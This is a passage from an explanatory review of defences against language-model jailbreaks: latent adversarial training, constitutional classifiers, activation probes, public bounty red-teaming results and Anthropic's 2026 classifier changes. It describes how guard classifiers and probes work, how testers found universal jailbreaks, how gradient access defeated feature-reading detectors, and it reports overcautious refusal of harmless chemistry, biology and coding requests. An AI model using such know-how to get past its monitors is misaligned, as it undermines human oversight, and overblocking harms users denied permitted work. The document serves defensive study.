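Latent adversarial training, which Casper and others applied to this problem in 2024, avoids searching for prompts. It changes the model's activations, the values that its layers compute while reading the prompt. The objective is essentially

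min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, h(x) + δ, y) ], with δ no larger than ε.

Here h(x) is the activations at a chosen layer for the prompt x, and y is the response the developer wants. Activations vary continuously, so the training can follow gradients as PGD does, with ε again limiting the size of the change. The hope is that one small change to the activations stands for many wordings, including some nobody has thought of. But a small budget may leave out the changes that real jailbreaks cause, and a large one may worsen the model's ordinary answers.

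A related method, short-circuiting, trains the model so that its activations on harmful material no longer lead to a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues thought it unclear whether either method alone could match their classifiers against universal jailbreaks, and they did not run that comparison.

### Screening prompts and answers

Their classifiers are language models fine-tuned to recognise forbidden content. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the guarded model generates it. They classify text by what it is about, whereas SAEgis looks for signs that an image has been attacked.

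The detector's training begins with a "constitution", a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers about both. The developers then translate and paraphrase these, disguise some with known jailbreak techniques, and have another model generate new attacks. The detector therefore gets adversarial training, much as Metzen and colleagues' image detector did.

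After every token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Later tokens cannot undo this, so training gradually shifts from using each token's estimate to using the highest estimate so far. For example, if the estimates are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the highest estimate so far at the last token is 0.7. Using the highest estimate from the start would make training unstable, because only one token in each answer would supply a gradient.

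### Three tests of the first system

In the first test, both classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and guarded that same model. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the system, explained its design to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that obtained answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak obtained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail the unrestricted model gave, and none obtained more than five answers with the same detail as that model.

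But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, and resisting attacks is much easier for a system that refuses so many ordinary requests.

The second version covered only chemical weapons and had smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a longer list of permitted subjects. The researchers tested it with automatically generated attacks, including techniques left out of its training. The attack success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

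Some of these attacks targeted classifier-guarded systems in general, but none could adapt to this system's responses. The researchers also chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, so the result may be slightly better than it would be on new attacks.

The third test allowed attackers to adapt. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants who passed at least one question and about 3,700 hours of attempts. The defence held for five days. In the last two days, four participants obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

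Two conditions favoured the attackers. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, the demonstration is a better guide to what a determined attacker can do than the 4.4% figure, which came from a fixed set of attacks.

### Reading the model's activations

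Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks succeeded because neither classifier received the whole exchange, and a prompt or an answer can look harmless without the other. They replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more computation, so they added a smaller classifier to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to the larger one.

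Their final version does the first screening with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's own activations. At each token, it computes

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b).

The list a contains activations from every layer, w and b are learned constants, and σ turns any number into a probability. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 values, the probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights.

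This formula scores each token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Two conversations may open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's raw scores (w · a + b) over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by the exponential of that average. A position averaging 3 then counts e⁷, or about 1,100, times as much as one averaging −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm incurs a large one.

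If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, also scores the exchange. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to give −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the combined score would not raise an alarm, although the probe's score alone would. On stored attacks, the pair did better than either alone, apparently because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's systems also have two stages, but the first checks only whether the subject is a sensitive one, such as biology.

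The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in half the detail the unrestricted model gave.

| System | Computation relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
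| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the guarded model, down from 23.7% for the earlier version. The 1% figure is consistent with taking 3.5% of 23.7%.

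The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are so small. If the final version were no better than the one before it, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. The guarded models also differed between tests, as did some of the questions and payments. A universal jailbreak may exist even if a bounty programme finds none. Paid testers found none for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools.

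Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper's sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is about a third.

One refusal in 2,000 is far below the 2% to 10% typical of the image detectors described earlier. This is probably largely because a classifier that judges a conversation's subject can easily pass the majority that have nothing to do with weapons, whereas an image detector has to look for faint traces of tampering in every picture. The refusal rate is therefore higher than average among people who ask about related subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did.

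Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Work on images gives reason for caution, because Carlini and Wagner defeated detectors that read a network's features once they could use the gradients. Outsiders cannot compute those gradients if the model's weights are secret, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the detector. Adversarial training changes the weights themselves, so its protection stays with the model unless further training removes it.

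### Safety training and classifiers measured together

Sharma and colleagues ran one experiment that separates the contributions of the model's training and the classifiers. They gave a random tenth of the prompts from their first bounty programme to four versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
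| Safety training and a prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the two classifiers together stopped about 96% of the rest. The automated test gave a similar result. For that test, the researchers kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, and 86% of these also worked on the safety-trained model.

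The comparison somewhat understates the effect of safety training. The prompts came from people who knew they had to get past a safety-trained model, so they had dropped approaches that it would refuse outright. The low starting figure of 16% probably reflects prompts reworded so much that even an unrestricted model gave no harmful answer. Safety training also includes more than practice on attacks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

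The experiment also did not test the classifiers on a model without safety training, so although it shows that adding classifiers to a safety-trained model helps a great deal, it does not show how much the training adds to the classifiers. If the untested system had also let through about 0.5% of the attacks, safety training would have added almost nothing. If it had let through 2%, safety training would have stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the classifiers.

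### Costs, repairs and ordinary users

Classifiers now add around 1% to the computation for each answer, which is no longer much of an argument against them. The bigger practical difference between the two defences is how developers respond to a new attack. Retraining the main model to resist the attack may change its behaviour for every user, and the resistance may not extend to variants. With classifiers, the developer can revise the constitution, generate new examples and retrain a much smaller model. A probe is less portable because it uses the activations of one model and needs refitting when that model changes.

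A repair in the summer of 2026 shows that this approach can be fast but can also increase false positives. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new general-access model, to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply a way to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. The government lifted the controls 19 days later, and the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure applies to a known attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

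Blocked requests to Fable 5 go to an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8. A false alarm therefore does less harm than an outright refusal would, but it still affects users who need the stronger model. In biology, Anthropic knowingly accepted many false alarms because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It gave Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, which means that a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

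Three months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are the same kind of filter. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei judged the existing classifiers to be below the standard needed for more powerful models, though he gave no figures for that standard. The decision means that, for its most capable models, Anthropic was unwilling to rely on safety training to make up for classifiers it considered too weak.
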